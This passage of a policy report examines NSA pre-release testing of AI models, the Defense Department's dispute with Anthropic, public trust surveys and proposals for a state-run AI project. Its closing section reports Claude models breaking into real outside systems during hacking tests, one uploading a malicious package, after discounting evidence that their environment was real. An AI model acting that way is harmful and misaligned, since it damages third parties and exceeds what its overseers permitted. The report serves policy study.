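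An unreleased model would also attract thieves. The order requires protection against leaks and disloyal insiders, but the NSA has already lost a collection of its own hacking tools.

Some of the agencies that are supposed to balance the NSA are weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury understands threats to banks but has little experience testing AI. The NSA escaped the steepest cuts but lost senior leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

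The order also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before testing is finished, or if the testers and the company disagree about a fault. Since participation is voluntary, the company could apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center doubts that many companies would dare to, given how the administration has treated those that refuse its demands.

### Proposals for checking the NSA

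The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, no other qualified person can catch a mistake. The federation does not want such important decisions to rest on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Under one proposal, the Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research centres as third-party assessors of private AI models. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The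 government approves cloud computing services in a similar way, with outside assessors doing the tests and officials deciding on the results.

An assessor could rerun a sample of the benchmark, check the scoring and report whether the evidence supported the label. That would probably catch many of the errors in the invented example. But the federation's candidates are more independent of AI companies than of the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors one of the four it names, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could correct the NSA's calculations but might be reluctant to report that the agency had set the threshold to suit itself. The federation accepts that assessment would add time and money, and even a week would be a substantial part of the 30 days.

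It also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, a partner might have to run an essential service and have staff who can install patches quickly. Publishing the criteria would be cheap and reveal no secrets about hacking. A small electricity company that did not get early access could then see whether it had failed to qualify or officials had preferred someone else.

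### The Defense Department's label for Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA wants. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

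On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a "supply chain risk" or to declare Claude essential to national security and force the company to supply it without restrictions. The label lets the department exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two separate laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

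On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets aside the label under the older, narrower law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The entire official justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Government lawyers had abandoned the memorandum's main point, that Anthropic could secretly reach into a deployed model, and conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

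She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential days before the ban, and the department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever. The judges also found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of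 its views on AI policy.

The majority's technical point is sound but applies to every company that trains AI models. Anthropic differed by openly insisting on two restrictions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint.

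The department has a reasonable case for choosing a different supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool. But Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. She objected to the much wider measures, such as the ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

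On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Of the two labels, only the one under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

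The dispute is better evidence about the department's political leaders than about the NSA's testers. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic. Still, other developers have to consider the dispute when they judge how voluntary the framework is. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. If a company thought refusing the NSA carried a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in business, its expected loss from refusing would be $50 million. Giving the NSA a month's early access would probably cost less, so the company would take part whether or not it trusted the tests.

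### The Commerce Department's June order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The department relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries could get round the models' limits on finding software flaws.

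If the warning was accurate, the department had a case for acting quickly, and export law exists partly for such emergencies. But the department gave only vague reasons and acted before the new testing process could have started. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because the department was using a different law. A developer could therefore complete the voluntary process, release its model and still lose its foreign customers overnight.

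The restrictions also affected the government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some NSA staff could no longer use the model. The administration later lifted the restrictions affecting the agency. The episode is better evidence of poor coordination than of a plan to punish Anthropic. Some people suspected that it was linked to the company's quarrel with the Defense Department, but the administration's allies denied any link.

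### How Britain and the European Union do it

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also depends on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, but the European Commission has legal powers over the companies.

| | American framework | AI Security Institute (UK) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
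| What the public sees | The order, but not the framework, threshold or results | Many test results | The main threshold; the law also requires a list of covered models |
| Can restrict a model | Not under the order | No | Yes |
| Developer's way to object | None in the order | No label to contest | Can argue for an exception, then go to court |

The British institute tests for several dangers, including hacking and help with biological weapons. In late 2024, the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly published pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic report also covered how easily testers could bypass the model's safeguards. The institute withholds details that would help an attacker, but other researchers can still see roughly what it measured and question its conclusions. Its openness suggests that the NSA could keep its tasks secret and still publish scores.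 Publishing them would carry some risk, since foreign spies could use high scores to identify which models are worth stealing. Like the NSA, the institute needs companies' goodwill to get models early, which gives it a reason to be tactful about bad results.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can count the operations in advance and can argue for an exception. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A smaller model trained specially for hacking may be more dangerous than a larger general-purpose one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

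Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

The Commission does not hack foreign networks, so it doesn't share the NSA's interest in getting the models for itself. But it has less first-hand knowledge of how such attacks work, and the Act does not cover systems used only for national security. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, so it doesn't have much of a record of using them.

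No American body has comparable powers over AI models in general. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

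## Surveys: who trusts the agencies, and whether trust follows the record

The NSA's testing scheme is voluntary, so it works only if AI companies hand over their models. Agencies also need specialists who will work for them and a public that will act on their warnings. All three depend partly on trust, which pollsters have measured for decades.

### Washington and its agencies

In the longest American survey series, 73% of respondents in 1958 said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". By September 2025 only 17% did, one of the lowest figures on record, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025). Other polls give higher numbers. *Trust in Government* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) put the figure at 24% of registered voters in May 2026, and a poll with a different question found one in three (Silva, 2025, *Only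 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*). Wording and sample affect the level so much that comparisons within one series are safer.

Few polls ask about intelligence agencies by name. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) did, asking 1,063 adult citizens from 9 to 11 February to rate the trustworthiness of 25 federal bodies. Each score below is the percentage who called an agency trustworthy minus the percentage who called it untrustworthy.

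| Agency | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | +41 | +49 | +43 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | +8 | +21 | +1 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | +5 | +24 | −3 |
| Defense Department | +2 | −34 | +54 |
| NSA | 0 | −20 | +38 |
| FBI | −2 | −22 | +35 |

The CIA scored −10 overall. The NSA scored zero, but opinion was split by party and many people were indifferent, with 42% choosing the middle answer or saying they didn't know.

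Gallup instead asks how good a job each agency is doing. In its *Agency Ratings* (2024), 50% rated the Defense Department's work excellent or good, compared with 41% for the FBI and 40% for the CIA. Another 31% rated the Defense Department's work "only fair", which Gallup doesn't count as positive, though some of those people may view the department favourably. This helps explain why agencies look better in polls that ask for a favourable or unfavourable view. Government Executive (2025) reported that in one such poll that August, 13 of 16 agencies had more favourable than unfavourable ratings.

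### Government and companies on AI

In August 2024, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). By February 2026, the share had risen to 67% in a survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the same survey, 59% doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

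The two questions concern different jobs, so they don't show that Americans trust companies more. Someone may expect a company to behave tolerably and still doubt that Congress can write a good rule. Anthropic (2026) made a fairer comparison by asking 51,993 people, in November and December 2025, whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, while 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies and 43% independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but little reason to invent a result in which companies like itself came last. With a sample this large, the five-point gap between companies and the government is very unlikely to be chance, but trust in both was low.

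Despite this low trust, 71% of respondents in the same survey thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can reasonably want the government to regulate AI even if they expect it to do so badly.

None of these AI questions covers the NSA or the military, but a survey from June 2018 did. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asked 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military, nearly the same share as for university researchers. Confidence in the NSA, FBI and CIA was lower. Most respondents had never used a chatbot, so their answers are a poor guide to current opinion.

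Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest was Singapore's 81%. Singapore's higher figure doesn't show that its agencies are safer, since it publishes much less about its security services than the United States does.

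### What AI researchers think

AI researchers trusted the military less than the public did. In a 2019 poll, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences reported high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. Still, 58% strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Many therefore objected more to particular kinds of military work than to the military as such.

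*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that both AI experts and American voters most often favoured treaties, international organisations and charities for managing AI risk. Fewer chose companies or national governments, and voters were more wary of governments than the experts were.

McClain and colleagues also polled 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 53% of whom lacked confidence in government regulation. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Too few government employees responded for their views to be reported separately, so we can't tell whether people who work inside an agency trust it more.

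The largest recent survey asked about worries rather than trust. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. One researcher listed the likely culprits as "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", though a single answer is little evidence of what the others thought.

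*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, supported the survey.

### Hanford, and the fear of speaking up

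Surveys of an agency's staff come closer to evidence of its safety practice than public opinion polls do, because most poll respondents have never seen inside an agency. This is particularly true when staff are asked whether they would report a hazard.

The best-known case comes from Hanford, where the Energy Department hired Bechtel to build a plant that turns radioactive waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer with a subcontractor, questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone that earned it a multimillion-dollar bonus. His employer moved him to a basement cubicle, where his lawyer said he did "no meaningful work", according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011).

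His complaint led the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to interview 45 witnesses. The board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) concluded that managers at both the department and the contractor behaved in ways that discouraged staff from raising technical safety concerns. The department's deputy secretary promised that workers could speak up without reprisal. But King (2011) reported that the department was trying to get the board's confidential records of the investigation, and the board's chairman warned that this could make workers fear retaliation.

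Later surveys at the plant had mixed results. *DOE: Safety culture needs improvement* reported that most workers in a department survey thought the safety culture was strong, though some feared retaliation. The results were more worrying among the department's own employees, who were supposed to supervise the contractor. Exchange Monitor quoted Senator Ron Wyden's reading of one survey, in which 70% of them felt unable to speak freely about safety, with no improvement in two years. By 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was less concerned, writing in *Effectiveness of Actions to Improve WTP Safety Culture* (2019) that challenges persisted but that the department could deal with them if it stayed vigilant.

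A complaint prompted the inquiry, so Hanford may be worse than most sites. But surveys probably understate fear, because workers who fear reprisal may doubt that the form is anonymous and hide their fear.

### The end of the common staff survey

Until 2025 the government surveyed its civilian staff every year. The Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey asked, among other things, whether employees could report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, and about 500,000 people usually answered. The intelligence agencies mostly ran a separate survey and published little of it.

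The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, cancelled the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) in August 2025. Members of Congress pointed out that the law requires agencies to survey their staff every year (Office of Senator Van Hollen, *Letter to OPM on Cancelation of FEVS*, 2025). The Partnership for Public Service ran a replacement survey that November and December. The employee engagement score was 32 out of 100, and 58% of respondents said their engagement had fallen since late 2024.

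FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that about 11,000 people replied and that the results are not directly comparable with the official ones. Staff chose whether to answer, and unhappy ones may have been keener to do so. This is a larger problem than the sample size, because a random sample of 11,000 would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point.

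In July 2026 the administration announced that agencies would run their own shorter surveys, according to *Trump changes up government worker survey* (Bogardus, 2026). An agency can now ask about its own hazards, which a shared questionnaire does badly. But critics in FedManager's *OPM Ends FEVS, Highlights Strong Accountability in Quarterly Survey* objected to losing questions that were consistent across agencies. If one department asks whether staff fear reprisal and another asks whether they feel "supported", nobody can tell which has the worse problem. Each agency also now runs the survey that evaluates its own management.

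### Does trust follow the record?

If trust follows performance, it should fall after an agency fails and recover after the agency fixes the problem. One pollster asked the same question in two polls, one before and one after several well-known failures.

| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence inquiries, 1975 | Trust in Washington | 36% (1974) | 33% (1976) |
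| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Trust in Washington | 31% (January) | 55% (October) |
| Snowden's leaks, June 2013 | Trust in Washington | 20% (May) | 17% (November) |
| Shooting of Donald Trump, July 2024 | Secret Service's job rated excellent or good | 55% (2023) | 32% (2024) |

The strangest result is from 2001, when trust rose by 24 points after one of the worst intelligence failures in American history. People rally to their government when someone attacks the country. The other two results for Washington show almost no effect, but they are weak evidence because the question covers taxes, pensions and Congress as well as intelligence agencies.

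Ratings of single agencies are a better test, and they fall after failures. Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023) listed the Secret Service among the best-rated agencies in government. Its rating fell 23 points after a gunman wounded the man it was guarding, on live television. The share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84% in the mid-1960s to 37% in 1975. But the FBI was already breaking up lawful political groups when its rating was 84%, so trust in a secret agency seems to follow publicity about its record.

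Party affects trust more, and faster. Democrats' trust in Washington fell from 35% in May 2024 to 15% in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office, while Republicans' rose from 11% to 20%. No agency's safety practice could have changed that much in those weeks. In 2023 Democrats rated 15 of 16 agencies more highly than Republicans did, but by 2026 Republicans trusted the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department far more than Democrats did.

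The same thing happened with AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that between 2024 and 2026 the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The overall share rose only five points because these shifts partly offset each other. Some Democrats may have been reacting to real changes, such as the dismissal of inspectors general, but Republicans became more confident after the same changes. A poll on the NSA therefore measures opinion of the president at least as much as opinion of the agency.

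### What low trust does

Companies share less with an agency they distrust, whether or not it deserves the distrust. After the press reported in 2013 that the NSA was tapping the links between data centres within Google's and Yahoo's networks, both companies encrypted those links. An AI developer that has watched the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic may likewise give the government's testers only what it is required to.

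Specialists may refuse the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. The Pentagon found other suppliers, but if the most cautious engineers stay away, an agency loses the people most likely to notice a danger.

People also discount an agency's advice. In 2018 an international standards body declined to adopt two NSA ciphers for small devices, largely because delegates from allied countries distrusted the agency after Dual_EC, though nobody had published a serious break of either cipher. Distrust weakens warnings in the same way. Suppose an agency tells a power company about a flaw that would cost $2 million to fix and $10 million if someone exploited it. The repair is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of an attack above 20%. A manager who believes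 the agency might put it at 50% and pay for the repair, while one who thinks the agency exaggerates might put it at 10% and do nothing.

Distrust can make agencies safer. Congress created its intelligence committees and the surveillance court only after it stopped trusting the agencies. NIST chose its newer encryption standards through an open competition partly because of suspicion of the NSA.

This argument holds for distrust that leads to inspection and eases when the inspectors find good practice. Partisan distrust is less useful. It means one party usually wants to investigate, but the party out of power may control neither house of Congress, and its interest tends to fade when it wins the White House. An agency that improves its safety practice also gets little reward from the public if opinion will reverse at the next election anyway.

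## Arguments over a government-run AI project

Few Americans trust either the government or AI companies to manage AI, but some people want the state to build or own the most capable models. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But Futurism reported that he did not think nationalisation very likely "on the current trajectory".

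A government-run AI project would make the state an operator of the technology. Agencies' safety records in that role range from good, as with the Navy's reactors, to poor, as at the Rocky Flats plutonium plant. Much of the argument depends on which of these a national AI project would resemble.

### Would one project race less?

The usual safety argument for a single project is that competing developers are tempted to skip tests. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examines what would happen if Western AGI development merged into one project. Companies would stop racing each other, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the safety gain could be modest. Regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes helps safety because companies scrutinise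 each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Forethought assumes that a country with a longer lead can better afford to slow down at a dangerous moment. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy might shorten it, and China might respond by merging its own projects. Roughly,

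new lead = old lead + time America gains − time China gains.

Suppose the United States leads China by twelve months. If a merger saves the Americans four months but provokes a Chinese effort that saves six, the lead shrinks to ten months.

A longer lead also helps only if the project's leaders use it for safety. The American atomic bomb project, for example, did not slow down when the German threat faded. Forethought adds that a government that merged its AI companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. The argument for a merger would be stronger if China showed little sign of speeding up in response, or if Congress decided in advance when the project must stop.

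### Theft

Supporters of a state project have a better case on theft. The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company then had strong enough security to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, let alone a foreign state. He proposes that the United States, its allies and companies jointly train models at heavily guarded sites. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by companies alone or by a single state.

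One project would also give thieves fewer targets. If three projects each had an independent 10% risk of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. A single project would be safer unless its importance attracted attacks that raised its risk above 27%. Forethought expects more serious and perhaps earlier attacks on a single project, and cannot tell whether this would outweigh the benefit of having fewer targets.

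The argument that a government-run project would prevent theft assumes that the state guards secrets better than companies do. The state has advantages in vetting and counterintelligence, but both the NSA and the CIA lost collections of hacking tools, and the CIA took almost a year to notice. The government could also help companies protect their model weights without taking ownership. The risk of theft would be a strong reason for a state project if companies kept failing realistic break-in tests even with that help, and a government site could pass them.

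### Power and outside checks

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to share its best models. Someone inside could secretly train a model to serve one person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. Congress could build checks on its power into the project's design, but Forethought had seen no plan that would clearly still work once the project became powerful.

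Many plans for a state project assume that outside checks would survive secrecy. The Manhattan Project had very few such checks. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Secret programmes now have more overseers, but some inspectors general have lost their jobs and the nuclear safety board has lost much of its access.

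Rival projects can make secrets harder to keep. In December 2026, two companies that had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography told the public that the weaknesses existed. If a single classified project had found them, the government might have told nobody else.

Forethought is very unsure of its verdict. It would reconsider if regulation proved unable to restrain competing companies, or if someone designed a single project that shared its technology and resisted coups. It also concedes that good versions of both arrangements depend on the government doing its job well. An agency too careless to run an AI project would probably regulate several companies badly too, so evidence of poor safety practice weakens the case for both regulation and nationalisation. It weakens the case for nationalisation more, because an agency that runs the project can cause an accident directly.

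### Keeping companies in the lead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about AI risk, would leave development to companies. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host government can block a dangerous product or stop a company from developing more advanced models, but it promises not to seize the company. To make that promise more credible, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept approving their use.

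Bostrom argues that this arrangement limits power because the company and the government can each restrain the other. He also thinks it is fairer, since an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to 1 (one person has everything), he scores an American project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and the scores measure how widely AI's benefits would be shared, so they don't show who would run it more safely.

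The model depends on property rights surviving a crisis. Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to seize a company that becomes central to national security, and in February 2026 Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model without restrictions. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares partly so that they will oppose a seizure. But these shareholders would also have a reason to oppose a long safety halt, because it would cost them money.

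Another difficulty is that ordinary rule-making could not keep up with very fast progress. Bostrom accepts this and suggests putting government representatives inside the company. His approach would look more convincing if a regulator had stopped a highly profitable AI model for safety reasons and the company's investors had failed to get the decision reversed.

### Seven features for a safer state project

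Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features that an American government AI project would need if it went ahead. She takes no position on whether the state should take over AI development.

| Feature | What it would involve | A precedent she cites |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangers | Regular reports, extra ones when models grow or gain listed abilities, and a protected way to dissent | CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence |
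| Emergency pauses | Any technician can halt training, but longer pauses need senior approval | Toyota's assembly lines |
| An oversight board | Civilian experts can legally block the training or internal use of a model | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
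| Treaty verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | A joint US–Soviet nuclear test experiment in 1988 |
| Geopolitical planning | A separate body tracks rivals and prepares for crises, including a coup inside the project | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| A plan for automated research | The board approves limits on how much work and authority AI systems receive | OpenAI's abandoned plan to automate safety research |

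She writes that "semi-structured interviews" with experts in AI safety and governance informed the list. In such interviews, the researcher prepares topics but can depart from them. The paper does not report how many experts she interviewed, what she asked them or how she chose them, and it does not separate their views from hers. The seven features are therefore one researcher's reasoned design and can't show what experts in general think.

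Some of her precedents are encouraging. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her plan for emergency pauses is also more specific than NASA's hollow assurance that anyone could stop an operation. A designated person would carry out each pause and would have no contact with the model, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable.

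The board is the most important feature because it could stop the project against its managers' wishes. Hastings-Woodhouse would model its appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but would add the power to block decisions. The safety board had already lost its quorum when she published her paper in September 2025. Giving the new board stronger powers could make its members easier to dismiss, since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets presidents dismiss members of most commissions that issue binding rules. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring training to stop whenever the new board lacked a quorum. A president who wanted the project to continue would then have a reason to fill the seats, though he could still fill them with allies.

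Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could follow strict pause rules because it would have no domestic competitors. She also expects the rules to cause delays, since nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project founded to beat China would come under heavy pressure to relax the rules. To support her argument, she would need an example of an agency that halted an urgent programme for months because its own junior staff had raised a doubt. The health department halted work at a Fort Detrick laboratory in 2025, but this is only a partial example because the laboratory was not racing anyone.

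### Control by degrees

The government may never need to take over AI companies completely, because it could meet most of its national security aims without doing so. On the "soft nationalisation" account, it gradually increases its control by placing inspectors in companies, limiting whom they can sell to, licensing large training runs or taking seats on their boards. Seizing companies worth more than a trillion dollars would also be legally and politically difficult.

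Events in 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. The testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, the export restrictions on Anthropic's models and the Defense Department's "supply chain risk" label all gave officials influence over companies the state did not own. The forecast assumes that officials will use such powers to make the country more secure, but greater national security need not make AI safer. The Defense Department, for example, applied its label after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use.

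Gradual control can also leave gaps in oversight. If Congress created a national project by law, it would have to consider who should inspect it. When officials instead combine export rules, contract terms and voluntary agreements, each part may have a different overseer or none.

### The political proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the bill he introduced on 18 June. Companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and a seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list that Congress provides, would vote the shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal representation on each company's board so that the government can block harmful decisions. According to Fortune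 (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law.

His plan assumes that public owners would put safety ahead of income. The bill would direct the commission to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", according to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan. A 5% dividend from the fund would at first pay every American about $1,000 a year. If a safety halt cut the value of the companies by 10%, each payment would fall by about $100. The commission would have to defend that loss to the public, so it would have a conflict of interest much like the old Atomic Energy Commission's.

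President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He described this as a partnership and said "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The shares would improve safety only if officials used them for that purpose. The administration's earlier use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open suggests that officials might have other priorities.

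That example comes from the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and partial stakes. He argues that public ownership would protect favoured companies from competition, weaken the country against its rivals and let officials influence what AI models tell people. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, shares some of these fears and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

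Thierer bases his case on the view that competition and general laws can deal with AI's dangers. He is persuasive about favouritism but says little about accidents. He praises the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected airlines from competition by controlling their routes and fares. But the government kept a separate agency to regulate aircraft safety, so the example is a better argument for separating economic regulation from safety regulation than for relying on markets.

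The left-wing journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take full ownership of the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), rejects any rescue of the companies' owners and complains that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". But if the Defense Department ran the nationalised industry, his proposal would strengthen the institutions he distrusts. He needs a civilian owner that could refuse the military, and the obvious candidate, the Energy Department, also makes nuclear weapons.

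Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a more conditional proposal. They point out that both companies' founders feared corporate control of AI and then gave in to the same market pressures. Their argument is strongest if profit is the main cause of carelessness. Evidence from the sale of nuclear reactors suggests it is not, but the buyers had a regulator that could shut them down, and American AI companies have no such regulator.

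### What the companies did in 2026

A case against state control should also consider the companies, whose conduct in 2026 was often poor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

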